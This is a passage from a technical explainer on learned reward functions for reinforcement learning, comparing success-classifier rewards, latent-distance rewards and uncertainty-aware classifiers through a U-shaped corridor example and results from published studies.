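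All of this can happen when the classifier makes no mistake in the usual sense. A success probability of 0.0025 for the dead end is a correct rejection, and with the threshold of 0.85 that Johannsmeier and Narang use, the dead end and the start would both earn 0. The logarithm magnifies differences among states that the classifier correctly rejects, and training does little to put those states in the right order. The cross-entropy penalty for a failure with an output of 0.0025 is only 0.0025, so lowering the output further barely reduces the loss. The order depends mostly on which states the network treats as similar to a goal image, so the slope that the logarithm restores may contain errors.

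*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* measures how well log p orders failures in practice, using 259 groups of four programs in which all four failed their hidden tests but some passed more of the individual checks than others. When two programs in a group differed, the one that passed more checks had the higher log p in only 62% of cases, against 50% for a random order. Even so, log p gave the learner differences in reward to learn from much more often than a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Under that binary reward, the four answers to a question had identical rewards in 74% to 93% of groups, depending on the subject, compared with at most 1.1% under log p.

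The same experiments also show the effect of the errors. On database queries, the average p of wrong answers rose from 0.36–0.40 on the first pass through the questions to 0.47–0.49 on the second, while the average for correct answers stayed near 0.95. Some of the gain in reward therefore came from more convincing wrong answers. Across the four subjects, the average p rose in all twelve training runs, but the share of correct answers fell in two of them.

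Programmers often put a floor under p before taking the logarithm, 10⁻⁶ in these experiments. In the corridor, this floor keeps log p from falling below −13.8. Going to the goal then gives the higher return over the 50-step episode, −198 against −322, because each step across the far end of the corridor now subtracts at most 13.8. But p is below the floor at the start and both its neighbours, so the agent's first step again doesn't change the reward. The reward first changes at the third step to the left or the fourteenth step along the route to the goal. The floor makes the reward faithful by removing much of the slope, and the remaining slope near the start still leads away from the goal.

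### Why the sign matters

When an episode ends, the agent receives no more reward, which is the same as receiving 0 for every later step. Ending the episode therefore gives a lower return than continuing if all the rewards are positive, and a higher return if they are all negative.

Suppose the corridor episode ends when the agent enters the goal cell. Under −log(1 − p), an agent that waits on (1,2) and enters at the fiftieth step collects 29.6, compared with 6.7 for going straight in. The raw score has the same fault. Under log p, each step of waiting subtracts 0.69 from the total, so the agent goes straight in.

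A negative reward is dangerous when failures can also end an episode. If the corridor has a hole one step left of the start, and falling in ends the episode, the return under log p is about −21 for falling in and −543 for walking to the goal and ending the episode there, so the agent does better by falling in. A robot arm could similarly learn to trigger its emergency stop.

The logit can have either problem, depending on where the classifier's boundary lies. It is 0 on (1,2), so the agent gains nothing by waiting there. If the boundary were half a cell further out, the logit on (1,2) would be 3, and the agent would get a higher return by waiting.

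Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, studied these effects in imitation learning, where a classifier distinguishes an expert's actions from the agent's. In one example, the expert goes from a first state to a second and then to the goal. The agent can instead step back from the second state to the first and repeat the first move before finishing. With γ = 0.99 and −log(1 − p) as the reward, this detour is worse than the expert's route only if the reward for the first move is less than about 2% of the reward for the last. At the classifier's optimum it is 63%, so the agent loops between the first two states.

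A positive reward can produce competent behaviour even when the classifier provides no information. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced their classifier with one that always output 0.5, so every step gave a reward of 0.69. They then trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. It reached about a third of the expert's score by learning to stay up. On a simulated arm that had to reach a block quickly, the same form of reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations. The logit had the opposite bias early in training. An untrained agent is easy to tell from an expert, so most of its rewards were negative and it learned to end episodes early.

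Their remedy is to add an artificial state that the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves, and to have the classifier learn a reward for that state, so that ending an episode has a learned value instead of an automatic 0. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that this means modifying the environment and making finite episodes endless. It also found that positive logarithmic rewards worked well on typical control tasks, whereas the supposedly unbiased form suited only particular kinds of task. Many typical control tasks resemble Hopper, where the agent's task is largely to stay up. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the preference for staying in an episode survival bias and argues that positive rewards are unsuitable when the agent has a task to finish.

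Another solution is to stop ending episodes at success. Sharma and colleagues use −log(1 − p) on a real robot arm that practises without episodes, switching between doing the task and undoing it after fixed periods. The agent cannot change the length of these periods, so the sign of the reward gives it no reason to delay. The reward is flat far from the goal, but demonstrations guide the robot towards it, and the undoing policy returns the robot to states that the expert visited. On four tasks, including hanging a cloth on a hook and inserting a peg, success rates were 30 to 70% higher than with a policy that only copied the demonstrations.

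### When the classifier keeps learning

The corridor's classifier has been fixed so far, but VICE retrains it with policy negatives. An agent that spends 46 of its 50 steps in the dead end adds many negatives from that cell. None of the positives show the cell, so the best possible classifier would score it 0, and log p would fall without limit. With a real network, log p falls only a limited amount, but that can be enough to make the agent leave.

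Suppose that after retraining, the classifier's output depends only on height, with a logit of −6 throughout the lower arm, 0 at the link and 6 in the upper arm. The dead end no longer has a higher reward than the rest of the lower arm. An agent moving at random from the start takes 96 steps on average to reach the link, where the reward first rises, compared with 459 to reach the goal. But the reward is constant within the lower arm, so it doesn't guide the agent toward the link. Policy negatives can remove a misleading reward without creating one that leads the agent along the correct route, and Li and colleagues found that VICE can still get stuck.

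Retraining the classifier also changes the reward. Singh and colleagues therefore store the robot's images and recompute the reward with the current classifier each time they reuse one.

An agent that succeeds often damages its own reward less with log p than with a threshold. Even if its successes push the goal's score in the corridor down to 0.5, log p at the goal is −0.69, still far above its value for any ordinary failure. With a threshold of 0.85, the agent would get no reward.

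### Results in simulation and on a real arm

Fu and colleagues tested VICE on three simulated tasks: steering a point through a maze (Maze), walking a four-legged robot to a target (Ant) and pushing an object with an arm (Pusher). They compared it with an offline classifier, trained once before the agent started, and with the true binary signal, which indicates only whether the agent has succeeded. Policies trained with VICE finished closer to the goal than those trained with the offline classifier. On Pusher, the final distances were 0.25 for the offline classifier, 0.09 for VICE and 0.17 for the true signal. VICE may have done better than the true signal because a sparse binary signal gives a near miss the same reward as any other failure.

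A policy still learns faster from a well-designed dense reward. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated three-fingered hand to move an object to a given position. With the object's position as input and a reset before each episode, the policy needed about 700,000 samples to reach a set accuracy with VICE's reward and 200,000 with a hand-written one. Without resets, it needed 1 million with VICE's reward and 500,000 with the hand-written one.

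Singh and colleagues point out that the original VICE was impractical on a real robot because it needed millions of steps and, for tasks with camera images, as many as 50,000 goal images. Their version, VICE-RAQ, reuses stored experience and asks a person about a few images during training, which reduced this to 80 goal images and one to four hours on the robot.

Singh and colleagues smoothed this classifier with mixup, drawing each mixing weight uniformly between 0 and 1. In simulation, mixup greatly improved the arm's performance at opening a door and picking up a ball, but slightly worsened it at pushing a mug. So a smoother classifier does not always give a better reward, even on tasks without a maze.

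In simulation, with ten goal images per task and five training runs per method, VICE-RAQ opened the door in nearly 100% of attempts. The fixed classifier and the true sparse reward each failed in all runs but one. Methods that used policy negatives solved the mug task in every run, whether or not they also queried a person.

On the real robot arm, Singh and colleagues also tried human answers without policy negatives, which separates the effect of the answers from that of the negatives. Each success rate is an average over ten trials.

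| Task | Fixed classifier | Human answers only | Policy negatives only | Both (VICE-RAQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Draping a cloth | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shelving a book | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The person answered 25 questions for the mug, 50 for the cloth and 75 for the book, out of 6,200 to 25,000 training steps. Singh and colleagues first considered asking about the images with the least certain classifications, a common choice in machine learning, but asking about the highest-scoring images worked better.

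The fixed classifier also used log p, so the logarithm alone did not produce these successes. They depended on keeping the classifier accurate in the states the policy reached. Later software such as *SERL* also pairs log p with policy negatives.

### A smooth classifier in a maze

In a U-shaped maze, a smooth classifier had the opposite effect. *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2024) tested several methods on a point that has to get from the bottom-left corner to the top-left corner, so it starts at the dead end of the corridor. One method was R3L, which Zhu and colleagues had built around VICE for robots that train without resets. R3L has a second policy that seeks out unfamiliar states, because an agent left at the goal learns little about the rest of the world.

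Yang and colleagues plotted the trained classifier's output over the whole maze. The output was correctly high near the goal, but it was also high near the start, on the other side of the wall. The agent followed the rising scores into the corner instead of going around the wall. Because the scores themselves were misleading, log p, the logit and −log(1 − p) would all have led the agent in the same direction.

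Yang and colleagues connect the failure to the classifier's input. The original R3L classifies camera images, but their version received seven numbers describing the state, and two points on either side of a thin wall have similar coordinates. They used their own implementation of R3L and did not repeat the maze with images, so it is unclear how much the input contributed. Using images would not necessarily remove the problem, since an encoder that recovered positions perfectly would also place the two points close together.

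Mixup would reinforce the error in such a maze. In the corridor example, blending 60% of the goal with 40% of the start gives the point (2, 1.2), which is inside the wall, and labels it 0.6. Such blends train the classifier to predict a higher probability of success closer to the goal along the straight line through the wall.

The robot results and the maze result are compatible because the tasks differ. As an arm pushes a mug across an open table towards the goal, the image looks more like a success and fewer steps remain. The same is true when a book moves towards an open slot. In the maze, the agent has to move away from the goal, as the classifier measures it, for most of the first half of the route.

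The arm's path need not be straight. For the cloth-draping task, Singh and colleagues also tried a reward based only on the distance between the gripper and its final position. The gripper moved straight there and left the box uncovered. The image classifier worked because its input images showed the cloth, and a cloth that covers more of the box looks more like a success, whatever path the gripper takes.

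Human answers would probably not have helped the agent in the maze. In VICE-RAQ, every state the agent visits is already in the training set as a failure, so a "no" from the person adds nothing. The questions correct states whose scores are too high in absolute terms and recover real successes that were labeled as failures. The maze needs a different correction, because the classifier already gives the corner a low success probability but gives the way out an even lower one.

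One can look for this fault before training by computing log p at each step of a successful demonstration. In the corridor, log p falls from −26 at the start to −55 at the lower corner, then rises to 0 over the last twelve steps. A long fall like this means that an agent following the reward from the start would turn back.

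## Distance to the goal in a latent space

Far from the goal in the U-shaped corridor, the log-probability reward nearly equals 6 − 6d, where d is the straight-line distance to the goal. A latent-distance reward uses a distance directly, without a classifier. It equals −‖z − z_g‖, where z is the vector for the current observation and z_g is the vector for the goal image. This reward requires no examples of failure, but what it measures depends on how the encoder learned to place images in the latent space.

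### What different encoders measure

Nair and colleagues call their method RIG, short for reinforcement learning with imagined goals. Its encoder learns by reconstruction, so two images get similar vectors when the decoder would rebuild them as similar pictures. Before receiving a real goal image, the robot practises on imagined goals, which are random latent vectors. It also reuses each stored step to learn about other goals, because only z_g has to change to compute the reward for another goal. The encoder keeps training on images the improving policy collects, because it can assign an arbitrary vector to an image unlike any it has trained on.

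An encoder can instead learn to place images by how far the task has progressed. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) trains one on videos of successful attempts by agents with different bodies, without anyone having to label the stages of the task. To find the counterpart of a frame in one video, say frame 20, the training method averages the vectors of a second video, giving far more weight to those close to frame 20's. It then matches this average back to the first video and computes the resulting frame number. The penalty is the squared difference from the starting frame number, so a match at frame 26 gives a penalty of 36. To keep the penalty low, the encoder has to give similar vectors to frames at the same stage of the task and different vectors to frames at different stages.

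The goal vector is the average over the final frames of all the videos. The reward is minus the squared distance to this vector, divided by a typical distance at the start of a video. Zakka and colleagues tested this reward on a simulated sweeping task, in which an agent pushes three pieces of debris into a zone. They trained the encoder on videos of three kinds of agent, then used the reward to train a fourth kind. The fourth kind learned faster with this reward than with the other learned rewards, including the raw output of a success classifier. That classifier was trained without policy negatives, so this was not a test against the best classifier rewards.

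Videos of successful walks through the corridor would teach such an encoder that the link comes later than the start, even though the link is farther from the goal in a straight line. But the dead end appears in none of these videos, so its vector could be anywhere, including close to the goal's.

A third option is to use a large vision model that has already been trained. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 14 of them on three sets of simulated manipulation tasks, 21 in total, in *For Pre-Trained Vision Models in Motor Control, Not All Policy Learning Methods*. They gave the agent one demonstration and computed the reward by matching the frames of its attempt to those of the demonstration so that the total latent distance was as small as possible. With MAE, a model trained to fill in hidden patches of photographs, success was close to zero on all three sets. R3M, a model designed for robots,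 was the best of the 14 for training policies to copy demonstrations, but it reached only about 25% success with this reward. The models that did well had learned to give matching vectors to different views of the same photograph.

A simple test predicted these results with a correlation of 0.91. It labels a photograph by the labels of its nearest neighbours in the latent space, which works only if nearby photographs tend to share a label. MAE did poorly on this test. A network that takes MAE's vectors as input can learn to select and rescale the useful parts, but a distance uses the vectors unchanged.

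Reconstruction can still produce a usable distance if the encoder trains on the agent's own images. *GoalLadder* (Zakharov and Whiteson, 2025) uses such an encoder, with vectors of 16 numbers. A vision-language model compares pairs of images from the agent's attempts against a written instruction. A chess-style rating system then ranks the images, and the top-ranked image serves as the goal until another outranks it. Average success over seven simulated tasks was about 95%, compared with about 45% for the best competing method based on a vision-language model, which made queries at the same rate. The early goals show partial progress, so the distance has to be a good guide only over a short stretch. Zakharov and Whiteson warn that visual similarity may be a poor measure of progress in other settings.

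### A distance read as a log-probability

RIG's encoder outputs more than one vector for an image. It outputs a normal distribution over vectors, with a mean z and a standard deviation σᵢ for each of the k entries. The logarithm of that distribution's density at the goal vector is

log q(z_g | s) = −½ Σᵢ (zᵢ − z_gᵢ)² / σᵢ² − Σᵢ log σᵢ − (k/2) log 2π

If every σᵢ has the same fixed value σ, this simplifies to −‖z − z_g‖² / (2σ²) plus a constant. The negative squared latent distance is therefore also a log-probability, up to a scale factor and an additive constant.

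A success classifier estimates the probability of success given the current state, whereas the latent distance reflects how probable the goal's vector is given the current image. A classifier can learn from its positive and negative examples that the mug's position matters and the lighting doesn't. The latent distance has no information about what matters for the task, so a change in lighting lowers the reward whenever the encoder records it.

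Based on the formula, one could divide each difference by its σᵢ to give more weight to entries with lower encoder uncertainty. Nair and colleagues tried this on a simulated arm that pushes a puck, and it did much worse than the plain distance. They suspect that very small values of σᵢ made some rewards enormous. A σᵢ of 0.01, for example, multiplies a difference by 100. A pixel distance, computed on images rebuilt from the vectors, also led to slower learning than the plain latent distance. Only the reward changed in this comparison, so it is the study's clearest evidence that the latent distance itself helped.

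Nair and colleagues also compared RIG with other complete methods. In simulated reaching and pushing, RIG performed nearly as well as a policy that used the true object positions for both its input and its reward. With two pucks, it outperformed that policy, probably because the position-based reward has its own local optima. On a real robot arm, after about 25,000 steps of training, RIG left the puck an average of 4.5 cm from its target over 15 trials, compared with 14.9 cm for a method that used pixel distance. The reward accounts for only part of this gap, because the pixel-distance method's policy also had to work from raw images.

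### Three faults

A latent distance can give too much weight to features that don't matter for the task. A goal image for the pushing task shows the arm as well as the puck. Suppose an encoder recovers both positions exactly, in centimetres. The distance is 10 when the puck is on its target but the gripper is 10 cm from its position in the goal image, and only 5 when the gripper matches the image but the puck is 5 cm off target, so the failed push gets the higher reward.

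The encoder may also record the object in a way that has almost no effect on the distance. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and colleagues, 2026) proves that an entry's average contribution to the squared distance is twice its variance. Take a vector of ten independent entries, where nine have a standard deviation of 1 and the tenth, which records the puck's position, has a standard deviation of 0.1. Multiplying the tenth entry by ten recovers the position exactly, yet that entry accounts for about 0.1% of the average squared distance, and the correlation between squared latent distance and squared puck distance is 0.003. With a real encoder, in a simulated task with a cube, the correlation between latent distances and the true differences in the task's state was 0.00, although a simple model could recover most of that state from the encoder's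 vectors.

A single goal image can also exclude other valid successes. Davchev, Sushkov and colleagues (2021), in *Wish You Were Here*, trained two simulated arms to plug one hanging audio cable into another. The arms can do this at many places in the air, so if the goal is an image of one connection, the others look like failures. They therefore keep a collection of end states from successful attempts, starting with the demonstrations. They draw one as the goal for each episode and add every new success. This widens the range of acceptable outcomes, but an unconnected plug just outside the socket may still be very close to the goal.

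The remaining problem is that, however good the encoder is, a state can look close to the goal and still be many steps from it, as in the corridor.

### The corridor under a distance reward

An agent in the corridor receives a reward of −d for each cell it reaches. If it goes to the goal, its rewards total −106.3, nearly half of that from the six steps to the link, and it receives 0 per step after it arrives. If it goes to the dead end, its rewards total −15.1 over five steps, and it then receives −2 for every step it stays. The table shows the undiscounted totals for this reward and for the squared distance that XIRL uses.

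| Episode length | Dead end, cost d | Goal, cost d | Dead end, cost d² | Goal, cost d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 105.1 | 106.3 | 230 | 836 |
| 51 steps | 107.1 | 106.3 | 234 | 836 |
| 100 steps | 205.1 | 106.3 | 430 | 836 |
| 202 steps | 409.1 | 106.3 | 838 | 836 |

In episodes of up to 50 steps, going to the dead end and staying there gives a smaller total penalty than reaching the goal. The reward is therefore unfaithful, and an agent that learns perfectly will end up in the dead end. From 51 steps on, reaching the goal is better and the reward is faithful. Squaring the distance raises this threshold to 202 steps, because it greatly increases the penalty at the far end of the corridor. Although both rewards rank the cells in the same order, they rank policies differently.

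The discount has a similar effect. With the unsquared distance, no step limit and γ at 0.99, the total discounted penalty is 100 for going to the goal and 205 for going to the dead end. With γ at 0.97, the penalties are 89 and 72, so the dead end gives the higher return.

In longer episodes, the dead end is still a local optimum. An agent that has settled there in 100-step episodes accumulates a total penalty of 205.1. The penalty rises by 7.7 if the agent starts each episode with one step to the right before turning back, and by 74 if it goes as far as the link before turning back. Going around the corner and stopping two cells short of the goal gives a total of 275.3. The total falls below that of the dead end only if the agent gets within one cell of the goal, where stopping gives 190.3. Better exploration could therefore get the agent out of the dead end in 100-step episodes, but not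 in 50-step episodes, where the dead end gives a higher return than going to the goal.

If the agent is rewarded only for the state in which the episode ends, the states it passes through on the way no longer lower its return. Ending at the goal then scores 0 and ending at the dead end scores −2, so the goal is best in any episode long enough to reach it. The dead end is still a local optimum, because ending one cell to its right scores −2.24.

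### Repelling pairs of episodes

*Keeping Your Distance* studies this situation and introduces a remedy called Sibling Rivalry. Its first example is a warped circular track on which an agent takes five steps and receives a reward for where it ends up. One point on the track is closer to the goal than the track on either side of it. Trained on the distance to the goal, the policy settles at that point and stays there. If the experimenter marks the point as an anti-goal and pays the agent for keeping away from it, the agent soon finds the goal. For an end state s that is not a success, the reward with an anti-goal a is

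min(0, −d(s, g) + d(s, a))

and a success earns 1.

In most tasks the local optimum is not known in advance, so Sibling Rivalry estimates it from the policy's behaviour. The agent attempts the same goal twice from the same start, and each attempt's end state serves as the anti-goal for the other. The attempt that ends closer to the goal shows where the distance reward is leading the policy. The learner excludes that attempt from its updates unless it succeeded or the two attempts ended close together.

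Suppose one attempt in the corridor ends in the dead end. The other attempt then gets a reward of −2 if it also ends there, −1.24 if it ends one cell to the right, −0.39 at the start, −0.20 at the lower corner and 0 at the link. The reward now rises in the correct direction along the whole lower arm, then stays at 0 in the upper arm until the goal, where it is 1. Later pairs of attempts supply other anti-goals.

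The experiments measured distance using true positions or by counting mismatched pixels or blocks, so a faulty encoder cannot explain the failures. In a maze with 50-step episodes, the plain distance reward led to the goal in none of five training runs, a sparse reward with a bonus for surprising states did so in one, and Sibling Rivalry did so in all five. When a simulated four-legged robot had to get around a U-shaped maze, the plain distance reward failed again, the surprise bonus led to the goal in two of five runs, and Sibling Rivalry did so in every run.

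A distance reward can keep an agent from reaching its goal even when no wall is in the way. In another task, the agent moves over a 13 by 13 grid of pixels, all initially off, and switches pixels to copy a picture. The distance is the number of wrong pixels. The agent can finish the picture without ever increasing this number, but early in training it acts nearly at random, and most of the pixels it switches on are wrong. With the plain distance reward, it learned not to switch any and made no further progress. Sibling Rivalry solved this task too.

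The remedy requires complete episodes in pairs and a hand-chosen threshold for how close two end states must be for both attempts to count. In the longest U-shaped mazes, where almost every position looks worse than the dead end, only a narrow range of thresholds worked.

### A sparse reward from a distance

A latent distance does not have to give a dense reward. Davchev and colleagues use a threshold ε:

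r(s) = 1 if ‖z − z_g‖ < ε, otherwise 0

Density and the choice between a classifier and a distance are therefore separate matters, and all four combinations exist.

| | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Success classifier | log p | 1 if p is above a cut-off |
| Latent distance | −‖z − z_g‖ | 1 if the distance is below ε |

In the corridor, with ε at 1, only the goal cell gives a reward, so nothing draws the agent to the dead end, but nothing guides it to the goal either. With ε at 2.1, the dead end also counts as a success. An agent that goes there collects a total reward of 46 in a 50-step episode, while one that takes the long way round to the goal collects 36. A threshold removes the misleading slope in the reward only if it is tight enough to exclude every failure that looks like the goal.

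Davchev and colleagues make this sparse reward easier to learn from by storing each attempt that misses its goal again with other goals. The attempt did reach some of these, so some of its steps now earn a reward of 1. They take the substitute goals from the demonstrations, rather than from later in the same attempt as is usual, so that the agent practises reaching states on the way to success. With 55 demonstrations, this raised success at plugging in the cable from 18% to 79%.

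Those figures come from an encoder that experts hand-designed for the task. In a separate comparison, an encoder trained with XIRL's method, which aligns attempts in time, did almost as well, and one trained by reconstruction did worse. A threshold on the distance makes the reward sparse, but which states fall within the threshold still depends on the encoder.

Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2025), in *Imagine Beyond!*, found another way the encoder can limit an agent. They trained RIG-style agents with a thresholded latent distance in four mazes seen from above and on a simulated arm confined by brick walls, and measured the share of evenly spread goals each agent could reach. With RIG's usual encoder training, this share stopped rising early. The encoder is trained mostly on images of places the agent already visits, so it represents distant places poorly and rarely generates goals there.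 When Castanet and colleagues gave more weight to images the encoder modelled badly, without changing the form of the reward, the agents reached far more of the goals.

### Latent distance as a planning cost

A latent distance can also guide an agent that learns no policy. The agent plans with a world model, which consists of an encoder and a predictor. The predictor takes a latent vector and an action and outputs the next latent vector. The agent tries many action sequences in the model and scores each by the squared distance between the final predicted vector and the goal's latent vector. It keeps the best sequences, samples new ones near them and repeats. Then it carries out the first few actions of the best sequence and plans again from the new image.

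The planner scores an imagined sequence only by its final distance to the goal, so it can choose a route that first leads away from the goal, but only if the route ends closer within the planning horizon. With a perfect model and a horizon of 14 steps, a planner at the start of the corridor chooses the dead end, at distance 2, because the best cell it can reach the other way is at distance 3. With 16 steps, it can get within one cell of the goal and chooses the correct route. Once in the dead end, it needs a horizon of 21 steps to find a better cell.

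Finding the route is a separate difficulty. A random sequence of 16 moves has a 1 in 65,536 chance of following it. The best of the other sequences mostly lead left, so the planner samples there next. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) notes that this kind of cost can have many local minima. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) points out that accurate predictions and varied features do not ensure that the cost is easy to minimise.

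Hu, Dubost and colleagues measured how much the latent space matters for planning. They compared LeWM, a world model that learns its encoder from scratch, with DINO-WM, which uses a frozen pretrained encoder. They also trained LeWM with an extra penalty, SCALE, that pushes latent distances between pairs of images to correlate with differences in the true state. The simulator supplies the true state during training, and the planner works from images alone. The table shows the correlation between latent distance and true distance, and success averaged over five planning budgets.

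| Task | Correlation, LeWM | Correlation, DINO-WM | Success, LeWM | Success, LeWM with SCALE | Success, DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (pushing a block) | 0.13 | 0.70 | 63.9% | 68.3% | 51.7% |
| Reacher (moving a jointed arm) | 0.18 | 0.46 | 78.8% | 81.4% | 73.3% |
| Cube (moving a cube) | 0.00 | 0.46 | 64.3% | 70.8% | 62.5% |
| Two-Room (navigation) | 0.41 | 0.85 | 82.5% | 92.7% | 98.2% |
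| PointMaze (navigation) | 0.52 | 0.50 | 80.9% | 83.4% | 90.4% |

SCALE raised success on all five tasks, by between 2.5 and 10.2 percentage points. To check whether the vectors just needed to contain more information, Hu and colleagues trained another version with a penalty that made the true state easy to read from the vectors but did not act on distances. The correlations stayed close to LeWM's, and success was lower than with SCALE on every task except Push-T.

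However, a planner needs accurate predictions as well as a good distance. On Push-T, DINO-WM's distances match the true ones far better than LeWM's, yet it succeeds less often. Its predictions there have about eight times the error, so the planner applies a good distance to inaccurate predictions. A planner can also succeed when latent and true distances are poorly correlated. LeWM solved 64% of the cube tasks with a correlation of zero. The correlation covers random pairs of images, whereas a planner only has to rank the outcomes it can reach from one start.

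SCALE corrects an encoder that weights the wrong features. If the true state it learns from is a set of positions, it cannot account for walls, because the distance between two positions is the same with or without a wall between them. Other recent methods change what the distance represents. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* trains the encoder so that latent distance approximates the cost of reaching the goal, and *Progress-JEPA* (2026) learns a cost from the number of steps between states in recorded demonstrations.

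## Classifiers that stay uncertain about unvisited states

In the U-shaped corridor, an agent that follows log p or a latent distance walks into the dead end. Retraining the success classifier with policy negatives can make the agent leave, but it then has no incentive to move toward the link, because the classifier generalizes its low scores from visited cells to unvisited ones. MURAL, the method of Li and colleagues, avoids treating unvisited states as certain failures. It scores them near 0.5 and lowers each state's score as visits accumulate, so the reward itself encourages the agent to explore.

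*Making RL tractable by learning more informative reward functions*, a Robohub article about the method, attributes the trouble with ordinary classifiers to overconfidence. These classifiers immediately give every visited state a reward of 0, which closes off routes through those states.

### Two refits for every state

MURAL takes its scores from conditional normalized maximum likelihood (CNML). To score a state s:

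1. Add s to the training data as a success and refit the classifier until its loss stops falling. Let a be the probability of success that the refitted classifier gives for s.
2. Take that example out, add s as a failure and refit again. Let b be the probability of failure that this classifier gives for s.
3. The score is a / (a + b).

If s lies far from all the training data, a flexible classifier can fit either label, so a and b are both close to 1 and the score is about 0.5. If s lies among many failures, the first refit can't raise the probability of success at s much without misclassifying its neighbours. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.99, for example, the score is 0.09. If s lies near the goal examples, the failure label is hard to fit, and the score rises toward 1.

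Information theory provides a justification for the division in the last step. Fogel and Feder (2018), in *Universal Supervised Learning for Individual Data*, compare a predictor with a "genie" that knows the true label of the test example. The genie uses the model refit with that label, so it gives the label probability a if s is a success and b if s is a failure. A predictor that gives success probability q has a higher log loss than the genie, by log a − log q if s is a success and by log b − log(1 − q) if s is a failure. Raising q shrinks the first gap and widens the second, so the larger gap is smallest when the two are equal, at q = a / (a + b). Both gaps are then log(a + b). This is 0.69 when both labels can be fit perfectly and close to 0 when the data rule one of them out, so it also indicates how much the data reveal about s. The guarantee applies only to label prediction, so an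 agent that uses these predictions as its reward may still explore slowly.

### From refits to visit counts

The score has a simple formula if the classifier is a table of success rates, one per state. Suppose state s appears in the data N times as a failure, once for each visit by the agent, and G times as a success, once for each goal example. The success rate that makes these data most likely is G / (N + G).

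With one more success, the best rate is (G + 1) / (N + G + 1), which is a. With one more failure, it is G / (N + G + 1), so the probability of failure is b = (N + 1) / (N + G + 1). The common denominator cancels:

p = a / (a + b) = (G + 1) / (N + G + 2)

For a state not among the goal examples, p = 1 / (N + 2), so CNML becomes a form of count-based exploration, which rewards an agent more for states it has rarely visited.

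The formula is also Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the observed counts before computing the success rate. *Laplace's rule of succession in information geometry* (2015) notes that the rule amounts to assuming, before any data arrive, that all success rates between 0 and 1 are equally likely.

Suppose the agent in the corridor has wandered about the lower arm but has never gone further right than (8,0):

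| Cell | Visits N | Goal examples G | Plain rate G/(N+G) | CNML score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5,0), start | 198 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 |
| (0,0), dead end | 98 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| (8,0) | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| (9,0) | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.50 |
| (0,2), goal | 0 | 98 | 1 | 0.99 |

MURAL uses the score itself as the reward, without a logarithm. In a 50-step episode, staying in the dead end yields a total of about 0.5, while walking to (9,0) and staying there yields 23.5. Once those 47 visits are in the training data, (9,0) scores only 0.02, and (10,0) becomes the nearest cell that scores 0.5. The explored area keeps growing this way, around the corner and along the upper arm, until the agent finds the goal. Walking all the way to the goal would yield about 40 even at the start, so the reward is faithful throughout the example. Unlike the thresholded reward, it also rewards the agent for reaching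 each new cell.

The agent's visits to the goal also count as failures. If it spent 1,000 steps there, the formula would give the goal a score of 99/1,100, or 0.09, which is lower than the score of an unexplored cell. Li and colleagues avoid this by drawing equal numbers of goal examples and visited states, 1,024 of each, whenever they prepare the classifier. If there is only one goal cell, its score then cannot fall below 0.5. However, N counts only the visits in the sample, so a cell the agent has seldom entered may be missing from the sample and score 0.5 again.

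### What similar states add

A robot almost never returns to exactly the same joint angles, so if each state had a separate success rate, nearly every state would stay at 0.5. A neural network generalises, so a visit also lowers the success rates of similar states, and a goal example raises them.

The simplest classifier with this property estimates one success rate for the area around the query state, giving distant examples less weight. The formula still holds, with weighted totals in place of N and G. Li and colleagues use a weight that shrinks exponentially with distance and reaches 0.1 at a distance they choose for each task. The table shows the results for the corridor when that distance is two cells and there are 100 goal examples, both without any visits and after 100 visits to the dead end.

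| Cell | Score before any visit | Score after 100 visits to the dead end |
|---|---|---|
| (5,0), start | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| (4,0), one step left | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| (6,0), one step right | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| (0,0), dead end | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| (10,0), lower corner | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (1,2), beside the goal | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| (0,2), goal | 0.99 | 0.90 |

At first the reward rises to the left of the start because the dead end resembles the goal, which is also why the straight-line distance misled the agent. The agent's visits then reverse the slope, so it does better by turning right. Resemblance to the goal helps in the upper arm, where the weighted score rises toward the goal before the agent has been near it. Plain counting would score every unvisited cell there at 0.5.

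The false slope lasts longer when the two places look more alike. In this model, the dead end scores above 0.5 until it makes up more than 10% of the failures, which is the weight that the goal examples have there. If a thin wall put the dead end only half a cell from the goal, that weight would be 56%, and the agent could spend more than half its time in the dead end before unexplored cells gave a higher reward. A failure that the classifier cannot tell from a success, such as a misplaced object hidden behind the gripper, would never score below 0.5.

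Visits can also lower the score of a place the agent still needs to reach. Here, 100 visits on one side of the wall cut the score of (1,2), on the other side, from 0.97 to 0.79. With a wider weighting, whole stretches of unexplored corridor could be scored as if the agent had already visited them.

### One gradient step instead of a refit

Zhou and Levine (2020), in *Amortized Conditional Normalized Maximum Likelihood*, point out that computing CNML exactly is feasible only for the simplest models. Their approximation relies on an estimated distribution over the network's weights. Li and colleagues needed 15 to 21 seconds per state on a graphics card just to refit the network twice. At that speed, one training round of 1,000 steps would take four to six hours.

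Their shortcut, meta-NML, takes advantage of how little the data changes between refits. It uses meta-learning, which trains a network to adapt quickly to new tasks. Each task consists of the current data plus one extra state, labelled as either a success or a failure. Training searches for starting weights from which a single gradient step (a small adjustment of all the weights that lowers the loss) comes close to a full refit. To score a state, the program takes one such step for each label and normalises the two probabilities as before.

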